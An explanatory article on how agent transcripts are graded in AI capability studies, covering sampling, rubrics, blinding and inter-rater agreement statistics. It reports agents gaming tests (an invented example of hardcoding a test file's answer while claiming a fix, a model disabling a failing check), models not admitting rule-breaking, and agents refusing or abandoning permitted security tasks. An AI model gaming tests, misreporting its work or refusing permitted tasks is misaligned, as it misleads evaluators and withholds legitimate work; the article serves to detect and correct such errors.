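# Grading agent transcripts in capability evaluations: human review, agreement between graders, and bias in self-reported times

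## What is a transcript, and what does a grade of one claim?

An AI capability study measures what an AI system can do, or what people can do with its help, by setting tasks and recording what happens. The tasks range from repairing software to growing cells in a laboratory. Someone then reviews the record and decides whether each attempt succeeded, why it failed if it did, and how long it took. Published figures such as "the model solves 60% of the tasks" or "people finish twice as fast with AI" are averages over many of these decisions, so their accuracy depends on the grading.

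Many of these studies concern AI agents. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), its American counterpart CAISI and several other bodies, defines an agent as a system that pursues goals autonomously by using tools such as a web browser, making decisions in sequence, and working out for itself how to do the task. In practice, an agent consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it, called the scaffold. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), this loop may run for a handful of steps or for thousands. It ends when the agent submits an answer or hits a limit on steps, time or cost.

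Much of this work happens in a terminal, a text window in which a user types commands and the computer prints the results. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems) built from terminal work. Each task has a written instruction that describes the desired end state, a container (a sealed-off computer environment with the necessary files and programs), and a test suite (a set of automatic checks on whatever the agent has left behind). A task attempt is one try at a task by an agent or a person, from the instructions to the final submission. Since a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators often have an agent attempt the same task several times.

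A transcript is the step-by-step record of a task attempt. "Log", "trace" and "trajectory" mean much the same thing. An agent's transcript contains the instruction, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their outputs, usually with timestamps and sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Transcripts can be very long. For AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, researchers collected 6,390 transcripts from agents built on nine models and working on 71 computer-security tasks, and many were as long as a novel.

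A person's transcript is a terminal log or a screen recording, and it tends to contain less than an agent's transcript about what they were trying to do and why. Chu and colleagues started from 80,870 terminal recordings that developers had posted publicly. These contained the commands and output, including typos and retries, but no explicit statement of the developer's goal, so the team used a language model to infer it. Someone grading a human attempt knows the task but still has to guess the reason for each command, because people rarely type their reasons out.

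### A repair that repairs nothing

Suppose a small program adds up the amounts in a file of invoices. Some customers write "1,200.00" and others, in the continental style, write "12,50" for twelve and a half. The program treats every comma as a decimal point, so it reads "1,200.00" as 1.20. The instruction to the agent is: "Totals are wrong when an amount has a thousands comma. Fix the program." There are two tests, one for each style. An invented transcript might run like this:

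1. The agent lists the files and opens the program.
2. It runs the tests. The continental one passes. The other, on a file called sample.csv, fails: the total should be 1,450.00 and comes out as 251.20.
3. It writes a message that the program confuses thousands commas with decimal commas, which is correct.
4. It changes the program to delete all commas and runs the tests again. Now sample.csv passes and the continental test fails, because "12,50" has become 1,250.
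5. It undoes the change and adds a line: if the file is called sample.csv, return 1,450.00.
6. It runs the tests, both pass, and it submits with the message "Fixed the handling of thousands separators." Four minutes have gone by.

The automatic test result is a pass. It requires only the final files and the test suite, so nobody has to read anything. But a test covers only what its author thought to check. To guard against this, Chu and colleagues try out each test suite before they admit a task. The suite must accept a known correct solution, reject an untouched container, and reject cut-down versions of the correct solution. These checks are sensible, but none of them tries a program written to fit the tests rather than the task, as happened at step 5.

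Tests can also reject correct answers. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents re-run the code of published papers. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a researcher then found that the grading rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so nobody could reproduce them exactly. Opus 4.5 scored 95% after these faults were fixed and it was given a less restrictive scaffold.

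An outcome grade is a judgment of whether, or how well, the attempt achieved the task. The invoice program should get a failing grade, since it still gives a wrong total for any other file with a thousands comma. The evidence for the grade is the instruction and the end state, and the quickest check here would be to run the program on a fresh file. The agent's closing message is not evidence. In Anthropic's example of a flight-booking agent, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database, whatever the agent has told the customer. Asking the agent afterwards doesn't help much either. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models did not reliably admit to breaking the rules of a task.

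CAISI found real cases like the invoice example in its own transcripts, including a model that had switched off a failing check in the code and left the cause alone. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, made a larger comparison. It asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written patches for real past bugs. All the patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that grades by running tests. Even after METR adjusted for noise in the maintainers' decisions, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some did not fix the reported problem, some broke other code, and some were only badly written. Because a badly written patch can fix the bug and still be rejected, an outcome grade means little until one knows what question the grader had to answer.

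The rule for grading awkward cases can determine the headline figure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it estimated the model's time horizon (the human completion time of tasks at which the model succeeds half the time) at about 11 hours if rule-breaking attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither number robust.

A process label is a judgment about what happened during the run, such as the cause of a failure or the step where it began. Assigning one requires the whole transcript. Kirgis and colleagues point out that graders cannot tell whether an agent exploited a loophole without the full instructions and constraints it was given. Even with the whole transcript, two graders can choose different labels without either being obviously wrong. One might write "special-cased the test, step 5", while another might say the failure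 began at step 4, where the agent abandoned a correct diagnosis and a half-finished repair.

These labels are worth the effort because agents with similar scores can behave quite differently. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, sorted 56 failed attempts on a corrected version of CORE-Bench by root cause. In 18 the agent had computed the wrong quantity, in 14 it had run out of time after repeated failed fixes, and in 7 it had given up without an answer. One model scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. In AISI's security tests, one agent refused in 10% of its attempts. A pass rate counts a refusal as a failure, although a refusal doesn't show that the agent lacks the skill.

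Subtracting timestamps gives the time an agent took. Here it is four minutes, but the program still does not work, so the time is hard to interpret without the outcome grade. For a person, one must distinguish recorded time, which comes from a log, timer or screen recording, from self-reported time, which is what the person says the task took. Recorded time still needs rules about when the clock starts and how to count breaks. It is also harder to interpret when people work on several tasks at once. Participants did so in a laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, so the researchers treated time to completion as a rough sign of overall efficiency and not as the speed of any one task.

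### Agents alone, and people with and without AI

The invoice example belongs to the simpler kind of capability study, in which an agent works alone. Each attempt produces a transcript, an end state and usually an automatic test result. The evaluator can repeat the study at will and usually reports a success rate.

An uplift study compares people who have access to AI with people who do not, or the same people on different tasks with and without it. Uplift is the change in success or speed that access to AI causes, and it can be zero or negative. Not everyone uses the word this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists organisations that reserve it for help to people with harmful aims, and notes that OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next. The paper recommends assigning access to AI at random, because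 people who choose to use AI may differ from others in skill or motivation.

The records from an uplift study are more varied. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a trial at METR in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in their own projects. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. The developers forecast how long each task would take, usually recorded their screens, submitted the finished code for review, and reported their own working times. The researchers labelled 143 hours of the recordings by hand, 29% of the total working time, to see what the developers had been doing. Hong and colleagues kept the chat logs and search histories of 153 novices, and had assessors judge success at each laboratory task without knowing who had used AI. This kind of blinding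 is feasible for a finished product but much harder for a transcript, because the transcript includes the conversation with the AI.

Nadgir and colleagues ran both kinds of study. After testing agents alone, they had five of the paper's authors try to reproduce results from 20 published papers, with an agent in half of the sessions and without one in the other half. Manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with an agent. That is probably an underestimate, because 5 of the 25 manual sessions ran into the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with an agent did. The team had no verified answers to check the reproductions against, so the study could not grade correctness or show whether the work was equally good in both conditions.

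An agent's solo score does not measure uplift, either. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models beat novices without it on seven of eight benchmarks, yet the models working alone frequently beat the novices who were using them. Some of the models' capability evidently did not carry over to the novices' results.

### Programs, people and models as graders

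A grader is whoever or whatever assigns a grade or label to a task attempt. A program, such as the test suite for the invoices, is fast and inexpensive to run, and it always gives the same verdict on the same evidence. But it can reject answers that any reader would accept, as in the "96.12" case, and it is of little use when success is a matter of judgment.

Human graders can recognise a valid solution that nobody foresaw, and Anthropic treats expert judgment as the standard for calibrating other graders. But they are slow and expensive, and their judgments vary. METR gave its maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, mixed with AI-written ones and without saying who wrote which. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human-written patches. They lacked some of their usual automatic checks, which may explain some of the rejections, but many presumably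 reflect the ordinary subjectivity of code review.

A model grader is a language model that reads the transcript or the end product and applies written criteria. It can grade free text and thousands of long transcripts, too many for a team of people to read in full. It costs more than a program, may give a different answer when run again, and needs to be checked against human graders before anyone relies on it.

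Most serious evaluations combine the three. Nadgir and colleagues used model graders to flag suspicious transcripts from high-scoring agents, then personally read the flagged transcripts and all the failures. In the original 45-task benchmark, they found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that an agent could solve by a shortcut. The original grading program could not have revealed these faults, since some of them were in the program itself.

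A study can go wrong in two ways after the last attempt is over. First, the graders may be mistaken or inconsistent, which are separate faults. The invoice tests would pass the bad repair every time, so they would be consistent but wrong, while two careful people might disagree about steps 4 and 5. Second, people may misreport their times. Suppose someone spends thirty minutes on a task and writes down twenty. If everyone underreports by a third, with AI and without, the ratio between the two conditions stays the same. If people underreport mainly when they have used AI, the study will show a speed-up that didn't happen.

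## How do people review transcripts by hand, and what do they find?

In a manual review, people read transcripts or finished work and grade them against written criteria. Evaluators have no standard procedure for this. Dubois and colleagues note that much of the knowledge about analysing transcripts is in blog posts and internal reports, and UK AISI lists the lack of a tight protocol for manual review as a weakness of its own transcript study. Still, careful reviews follow much the same steps, each of which guards against a particular bias. The evaluators choose which attempts to read, write a rubric (the rules for assigning each grade), try it out and train the graders. They then hide information that might sway the graders, have them grade separately, settle any disagreements and report how they did the review.

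### Choosing which attempts to read

In a small study, people can read every transcript, which avoids selection bias. This is impractical with thousands of long transcripts, and the next best choice is a random sample. Each transcript then has the same chance of being chosen, so the share of sampled transcripts with faults estimates the share in the whole set.

Random samples often miss rare events, though. If 2 in every 1,000 transcripts contain an undeserved pass, a random sample of 100 will include none of them about 82% of the time (0.998¹⁰⁰). As a rule of thumb, a reviewer who reads *n* random transcripts and finds nothing can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 3% for 100 transcripts. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour for this reason.

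Evaluators can use a stratified sample, dividing the attempts into groups and drawing some from each, so that a rare kind of attempt isn't left out by chance. Dubois and colleagues suggest grouping by score and transcript length, and taking more from small but important groups. They also suggest looking for surprises, such as a success in suspiciously few steps or an agent that solves hard tasks but fails easier ones.

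Reading only the transcripts with surprising results helps evaluators find faults, but it gives a poor estimate of how common those faults are. It also biases scores towards what the evaluator already believed. For example, an evaluator who expects a model to be weak will double-check its passes and find some errors that lower its score.

The same problem arises, even with perfect graders, when people read only the passes or only the failures. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and the tests pass 600 of them. Sixty of those passes are undeserved, like the invoice repair, and 40 of the 400 failures are good solutions that the tests wrongly rejected. The true success rate is (540 + 40) / 1,000, or 58%. A team that reads only the passes will remove the 60 bad ones and report 54%, while a team that reads only the failures will add the 40 good ones and report 64%. Both figures are further from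 the true rate than the uncorrected 60%.

The true success rate is *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*, where *p* is the pass rate on the tests, *a* is the share of passes that are undeserved and *b* is the share of failures that are undeserved. Evaluators who read only passes are assuming that *b* is zero, and those who read only failures are assuming that *a* is zero. They can estimate both by reading a random 100 passes and a random 100 failures instead of all 1,000 transcripts, as long as they then weight the two groups by their real sizes. If they pooled the 200 transcripts without weighting them, they would find about 100 successes and report 50%.

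METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the comparison with project maintainers, mostly covers patches that passed the tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) METR assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. As a check, the maintainers also reviewed 31 failing patches, covering 27 reported problems, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch for only one of the 27. Correcting for that rate made little difference to the results. METR did not pick the 31 patches at random, so the check is rough, but it is much better than assuming *b* is zero.

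### Writing the rubric and trying it out

Without a rubric, graders apply their own standards, which can shift as results come in. Dubois and colleagues noticed that agents were scoring unexpectedly low on security tasks, read some of the transcripts, and found agents declining key steps as too dangerous. To count these cases, they defined four categories: no refusal, a partial refusal in which the agent still makes meaningful progress, an indirect refusal in which it avoids the task without saying so, and a critical refusal in which it never tries. Without these definitions, two careful readers could easily have counted different numbers of refusals.

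The guide recommends including examples of what does and does not belong in a category, and adding an "other" category so that graders don't force an unforeseen case into the nearest label. Most of this advice is about rubrics for model graders, but it applies to human graders too. In the invoice example, one grader placed the start of the failure at step 4 and another at step 5. A rule such as "choose the step that put the fault into the submitted program" is somewhat arbitrary, but it would lead both graders to choose step 5.

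Graders also need to know what the agent was allowed to do. When CAISI reviewed its old transcripts, it found that its instructions were inconsistent. Some lacked a rule the evaluators had meant to enforce, and others prohibited things they considered reasonable. After CAISI rewrote the instructions, its review tool raised fewer false alarms. A person grading under the old wording would have had to guess which rules applied.

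A pilot, in which graders apply the draft rubric to a small batch of transcripts, reveals such problems early. Disagreements are the most useful part of the pilot. CAISI, for example, used cases on which its model reviewers disagreed to find and rewrite unclear rules. Changing the rubric halfway through the real grading would hold early and late attempts to different standards. METR had a mild case of this when the first few patches it sent to maintainers contained leftover debugging files. It told the maintainers to ignore the files, then began deleting them before sending later patches. Evaluators should leave pilot transcripts out of the final results, or at least have them graded afresh, because they have fitted the rubric to those transcripts.

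Training graders helps prevent mistakes that come from not understanding the work. These mistakes may bias the grades, since a grader who doesn't know a tool may mistake an unusual but valid solution for an error. Experts need less training but are harder to find. METR recruited active maintainers by email, paid them by the hour, and offered a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

### Hiding names, grading separately and settling disagreements

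Graders who know that a transcript comes from a famous model, or from the group of participants with AI, may see what they expect to see. Blinding prevents this by hiding where the transcript came from. Dubois and colleagues add that graders should not know what result the researchers hope for, or what an automated scanner has already concluded about the transcript. Graders also should not know the test result when their grade of the outcome is meant to be independent.

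METR told its maintainers that some of the patches came from humans, but nothing else about who wrote them. It also told them that the patches had passed an automatic grader, because the maintainers could not run their usual checks on old versions of the code. Knowing this may have made them more lenient overall, but it gave them no reason to favour one model over another. METR does not claim that the blinding was complete. AI-written code often has a recognisable style, and the human patches were already part of the projects.

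Transcripts are even harder to disguise. In UK AISI's study, one model's message giving up on a task began "My dearest friend". Anyone who had read a few of that model's transcripts would recognise the next one. Removing model names from the files is still worth doing because it takes almost no effort. If the transcript reveals the study arm, one person can grade the finished product without seeing the transcript while another assigns the process labels.

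Dubois and colleagues consider one careful grader enough for a plain fact, such as whether a command ran, but want several for anything subjective. Those graders should work without seeing each other's grades, so that one confident person doesn't determine the result. Independent grades also let evaluators measure inter-rater reliability, for instance with Cohen's kappa.

The order in which graders see attempts can also affect their judgments, because graders get tired or start comparing each attempt with the one before. Random ordering spreads these effects across the models. METR's maintainers had to review several models' patches for the same problem, so METR sent the patches in waves, with no problem appearing twice in one wave. When METR tested for drift between waves, holding the model and the problem constant, the chance of acceptance rose by an estimated 1.6 percentage points per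 wave, with a standard error of 3.7. This is no evidence of drift, but the uncertainty range of roughly −6 to +9 points per wave allows for a modest effect.

Adjudication keeps the final grade from depending on who read the transcript. Graders can vote by majority, bring in a third grader, or use the Delphi method, in which they see the group's anonymous answers and revise their own over several rounds. Evaluators should keep the original grades, because people who have just discussed a case will naturally agree about it, even if the rubric was unclear.

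The last step is to report how the evaluators chose the transcripts, how many they read and excluded, what the graders knew, how often the graders agreed, and the score before and after correction. This makes it harder to publish only the convenient corrections. CAISI also encourages evaluators to share the transcripts. The SWE-bench project hosts logs from the agents on its leaderboard, so when someone discovered a loophole in the benchmark, outsiders could check how much it had affected the published results.

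### What AISI found in failed attempts

UK AISI's study used capture-the-flag tasks, security puzzles in which the agent has to break into or take apart a system to find a hidden string called the flag. Nine models from two developers, dating from February 2024 to May 2025, each made ten attempts at every task. AISI replaced the models' names with the labels A1 to A4 and B1 to B5. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right flag, filled the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), or used 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.

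In the study, researchers manually read only a sample of failed transcripts from ten tasks, noting anything that suggested a software bug or a capability that the agent was not using. They then measured how widespread these problems were by running programs over all the transcripts to count messages and tool calls, searching for telltale phrases, and having a language model look for particular statements in a subset.

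The most serious problem was refusal. In about 30% of B4's transcripts, which were some 800 messages long, 95% of the agent's messages were variants of an apology for not being able to comply. It usually submitted the apology as a flag, and it called the flag-submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. B5 refused less often, but 31% of its transcripts contained a usage-policy warning from its developer.

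How much refusals distort a score depends on how they are spread across tasks. AISI's headline figure was the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. A model that refuses three attempts at every task still has seven chances at each, but if it refuses all ten attempts at 30% of the tasks, those tasks count as unsolved although the model never tried them. AISI concluded that the refusals limited what it could claim about B4's ability, and that B4's pass rate might have been much higher without them.

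Other models (A1, B2 and B3) would make a first attempt at a task and then declare it impossible, ask the user for help, or summarise their progress and stop. In a scan of ten tasks that no model had solved, between 20% and 60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 contained a statement of this kind. These "soft refusals" are harder to interpret than outright refusals, because the agent may have been able to continue or may have been right that it had run out of ideas.

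AISI found little sign that the tools were broken. Every model called every tool at least once, and a negligible number of calls were badly formed. But some agents often wrote messages without calling a tool, even though their instructions required a call every time. B1, B2 and B3 called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, and AISI puts two agents below 50% in its shorter summary of the study. Whenever an agent didn't call a tool, the scaffold inserted a message urging it to continue, and these messages took up space in the context window. AISI thinks better-worded prompts might have led agents to call tools more often.

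A3 and A4 also hardly reasoned before their messages, although AISI had set all the models with a separate reasoning mode to do so at a high level. B4 and B5 produced about as much reasoning as other output. The study did not test whether A3 and A4 would have solved more tasks if they had reasoned more.

Because the researchers read only failures, they could find reasons why the scores were too low but not undeserved passes. They had one automatic check for undeserved passes. No transcript contained fewer than two messages from the agent, so there were no instant successes of the sort that a lucky guess or a broken grader would produce. This check is weak because an agent can also cheat over many messages. UK AISI acknowledges that it could not use its sample to put statistical limits on how common each problem was, and that it only spot-checked the language model's labels.

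### Passes that did not solve the task

CAISI searched for the opposite error. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task works in practice. They distinguish solution contamination, in which the agent gets information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, in which the agent passes the automatic check without doing the intended work. The invoice repair is an example of grader gaming.

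CAISI ran a language-model tool over transcripts from its past evaluations, and people then verified each case of successful cheating it reported. Each type of cheating accounted for 0.1% to 0.3% of the logs on two public benchmarks, and the figure was 4.8% on an internal security benchmark. These are lower bounds, because the human check removed false alarms but could not recover cases the tool had missed. The figures are also unsuitable for ranking models, because CAISI had collected the transcripts for other purposes and had more attempts from some models than from others.

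On the internal benchmark, several models got past the same few tasks in unintended ways, so a sample should include attempts at every task. CAISI also found that agents tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. Reviewers can concentrate on the passes if they only want to correct the score, but they have to read failures too if they want to know how often agents break the rules.

AISI now reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes, to make sure cheating has not inflated the results. In its 2026 analysis of security tests, every model sometimes tried to cheat. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, its reported results contain no undetected cheating. It cannot be certain, because reviewers have no record of the cases they missed. The extra checking slows down its evaluations.

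### When reviewers read code that passed the tests

A pass can mislead even when the agent doesn't cheat, because code that solves the stated problem may still be code that nobody would want. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares test results with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had already completed these tasks, in 1.3 hours on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet then attempted them without seeing the tests and passed 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

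METR's staff reviewed one randomly chosen run from each of 15 tasks, leaving out three other tasks for lack of time. They excluded several other runs because the agent had found the human solution online. Of the 15 runs reviewed, four had passed the tests and 11 had failed. The rubric listed five faults, each marked as present or absent. A patch counted as ready to merge only if it had none of these faults, and all 15 patches had at least one.

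| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Major parts lack adequate tests | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of the 9 that needed it | 3 |
| Formatting or typing problems | 8 | 3 |
| Other problems with code quality | 7 | 2 |

METR reviewed both patches that passed the tests and patches that failed them, so the table covers both kinds of grading error. Judged on core function alone, one in four passing patches should have failed, and none of the 11 failing patches should have passed. The passing patches mostly needed tidying up, which the reviewers estimated would take a person 26 minutes on average. METR considers this estimate very rough because the reviewers were not the original developers.

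The study had only four passing patches, too few to estimate precisely how often reviewers reject passing code. Reviewers accepted none of the four, which is compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as about 53%. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) uses the wording "very rarely passed manual review", which is about as strong a conclusion as the numbers allow.

The 2026 follow-up is much larger, and its reviewers were maintainers of the projects. METR gave them the 47 human-written patches, as well as patches by five models for 95 problems from three projects. The maintainers either accepted each patch or asked for changes and gave their main reason. Before any adjustment, they accepted between a third and a half of the work that passed the tests.

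That overstates the problem, because the same maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw 34% becomes 50%. The adjusted acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7.

The adjustment treats the human acceptance rate, 68%, as a measure of how often maintainers would accept a patch that deserves it. If maintainers recognised some of the human patches and accepted them without proper review, that rate is too high and the adjusted AI scores are too low. METR also tried a looser criterion, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, and got very similar results.

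It is less clear how much the gap depends on the individual reviewer. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so their gaps could reflect either a strict maintainer or a demanding project. The two scikit-learn maintainers split their patches at random instead of both grading the same ones, and METR reports no figure for agreement between them.

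The two METR studies used different standards, which explains part of the difference between "none" and "roughly half". In 2025 all four passing patches fell short on test coverage, but in 2026 METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The 2025 tasks were also much bigger, with human solutions averaging over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in 2026.

The time horizon depended heavily on the grader. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the follow-up, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when tests judged success and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. METR is confident that the gap is large but not about its exact size, because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. It also does not regard the gap as a fixed limit on what agents can do, because the agents had one try and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's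 comments and revise the patch.

### Labelling what developers do on screen

A screen recording has no list of messages or tool calls for a program to count, so someone has to watch it. Becker and colleagues published the full instructions for the people who labelled recordings in METR's trial with developers, which are a good example of a written protocol. The labellers covered 128 recordings totalling 143 hours and sorted the developers' time into 27 activities at a resolution of about 10 seconds.

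The labellers had to be competent programmers who had already used the AI features of Cursor, the code editor that most of the developers worked with. They each claimed the next video on a shared list, took time-stamped notes as they watched, and rewound when necessary to get the start and end of each activity right. For videos longer than 20 minutes, they saved their notes in 20-minute portions. They then labelled each stretch of time with an activity, such as reading code, running tests or waiting for the AI to respond. When the developer was using AI, the labellers also recorded the purpose and the model.

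People switch constantly between reading and writing code, so labellers were to count a whole stretch as writing if writing took up more than half of it. Reading received its own label only if it lasted about 30 seconds. Timestamps could be a few seconds out, but labellers were to avoid errors of 10 seconds or more. When they could not tell what a developer was doing, they were to enter "unknown" so that the researchers could return to it later, whereas a guess would have looked the same as a confident label in the finished data.

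The researchers planned to check one submission in ten against answers they had worked out by hand, and to pay a $250 bonus to labellers who came close. The paper doesn't report the results of these checks or any figure for agreement between labellers. The 10-second figure therefore describes how finely the labellers divided the time, and nobody outside the project can tell how accurate the labels are.

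Becker and colleagues excluded recordings from the analysis if the developer had violated the rules on AI use, if more than 10% of the video was broken, or if the length differed by more than 20% from the time the developer had reported. That left 74 recordings, totalling 84 hours. They also used the labels to check compliance, and found that a developer had used AI in three of the 54 labelled recordings of tasks on which it was forbidden, at least once apparently by accident.

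The sample leans towards short tasks. Labelling is slow, so the team had the shorter recordings labelled first to complete as many as possible. The 128 recordings average about 67 minutes, while the tasks in the trial took two hours on average (some tasks may have had more than one recording). Many developers also didn't record small changes they made after a review. The team acknowledges that both factors may bias its estimates of how developers divided their time. For example, if reading the task description takes five minutes however long the task is, a sample of short tasks will exaggerate the share of time developers spend reading it.

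Labellers could not be blinded, because they had to mark AI use and so could see which condition the developer was in. The labels also differ between the conditions. When a developer edited code that the AI had written, labellers were told to mark it as "AI code cleaning" instead of "writing code". This rule may explain part of why developers with access to AI spent a smaller share of their time actively coding. Comparing how much time developers spent editing code with and without AI would require adding the two labels together.

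## How is agreement between graders measured?

A research team can check how consistent its graders are by having two of them grade the same attempts separately and comparing the results. Suppose graders A and B read the same 100 transcripts and mark each attempt as a pass or fail. In the first example, about half of the attempts pass.

Table 1: passes are common

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
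|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A fails | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Raw agreement, written *p*ₒ, is the share of attempts that both graders grade the same way. Here they agree on 40 passes and 45 fails out of 100 attempts, so raw agreement is 85%.

Two graders would often agree even if one of them never opened the transcripts. If B handed out 45 passes at random, B would on average pass 45% of the 50 attempts that A passed, which is 22.5, and fail 55% of the 50 that A failed, which is 27.5. They would agree on about 50 attempts by luck. In general, the agreement to expect by chance is

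*p*ₑ = (A's pass rate × B's pass rate) + (A's fail rate × B's fail rate).

For Table 1 this is 0.50 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.50. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced a correction for chance in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960). Cohen's kappa is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

The numerator is the graders' agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For Table 1, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. Kappa is 1 if the graders always agree, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often.

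### Why rare passes lower kappa

Now suppose the tasks are so hard that the agent almost always fails.

Table 2: passes are rare

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| A fails | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

Raw agreement has risen to 90%, but two graders who each fail 93 of 100 attempts will agree on most of them regardless of what the transcripts contain. Chance agreement is 0.07² + 0.93², or about 0.87, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. Vach and Gerke (2023) point out in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa* that lopsided grades also limit how low raw agreement can go. If each grader passes seven of 100 attempts, they can disagree on at most 14, so raw agreement cannot fall below 86%.

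Kappa can be lower when successes are rare, even if the graders are just as accurate. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, shows this with a simple model in which each grader is as likely to be right about a success as about a failure, and the two graders make errors independently. In this model, raw agreement doesn't depend on how common success is, but kappa does. If both graders are right 95% of the time, their raw agreement is 90.5%. By Gwet's formula, kappa is 0.81 when half of the attempts truly succeed, 0.61 when 10% do, and 0.25 when 2% do.

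In the 2% case, the model's expected counts for 100 transcripts round to those in Table 2. Raw agreement of 85%, as in Table 1, would correspond to graders who are right only about 92% of the time. So the pair with the much lower kappa could be more accurate.

The low kappa correctly indicates that the graders' passes are unreliable. B passed only two of the seven attempts that A passed. In the 95% model, only about 28% of the attempts that a grader passes are real successes, because mistaken passes among the 98 failures outnumber the two successes. A researcher who wanted to study how the agent succeeds could not rely on either grader's list of passes, but the same grades are good enough to show that the agent usually fails.

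### Two alternatives to kappa

Some statisticians consider the drop from 0.70 to 0.23 a defect and have proposed measures that avoid it. One is the prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which Byrt, Bishop and Carlin described in 1993. Hsu explains in *Reliability/cate/Kappa Variations* (2023) that PABAK replaces the counts of joint passes and joint fails with their average, and does the same for the two kinds of disagreement. Table 2 becomes 45 joint passes, 45 joint fails and 5 disagreements each way. Chance agreement is then always 0.50, so the formula reduces to 2*p*ₒ − 1, which gives 0.80 for Table 2.

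The weakness of PABAK is that it is only raw agreement on a different scale. A reader who knows that agreement was 90% learns nothing more from 0.80. Vach and Gerke's argument that raw agreement is impossible to interpret without the pass rates therefore applies to PABAK as well. It is more useful for explaining a particular kappa. Byrt and colleagues showed that

κ = (PABAK + BI² − PI²) / (1 + BI² − PI²).

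The bias index (BI) is the difference between the graders' pass rates, and the prevalence index (PI) is the share of transcripts both graders passed minus the share both failed. In Table 2, BI is 0 and PI is −0.86, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 0.23. The whole gap between 0.80 and 0.23 arises because passes are rare.

Gwet's alternative, AC1, has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet assumes that graders know the right answer for most cases and guess pass or fail with equal probability for the rest. Agreement by chance can happen only when at least one grader is guessing, and then it happens half the time. Nobody can see which grades were guesses, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the grades are split. If π is the average of the two pass rates, the estimated share is 4π(1 − π), which is 1 for an even split and close to 0 when nearly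 all the grades are the same. The chance term is half of that, 2π(1 − π). In Table 2 it is 2 × 0.07 × 0.93, or 0.13, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13), or about 0.89.

Vach and Gerke reject AC1 as a substitute for kappa. They observe that 2π(1 − π) is the rate at which two independent graders with the same pass rate would *disagree*, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. As a result, AC1 can be high even when the two sets of grades are unrelated. If A and B each passed seven of the 100 attempts, chosen at random, they would agree on about 87, and kappa would be 0, but AC1 would be about 0.85, barely below the 0.89 in Table 2.

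Gwet proves that AC1 has less bias than kappa when success is very common or very rare. Vach and Gerke respond that Gwet measures bias against a "true" value defined by the same coin-tossing model, so the result is unsurprising. Their objection is convincing for transcripts, because an even split of grades may only mean that the agent solves half the tasks, and a lopsided split is no evidence that the graders were competent.

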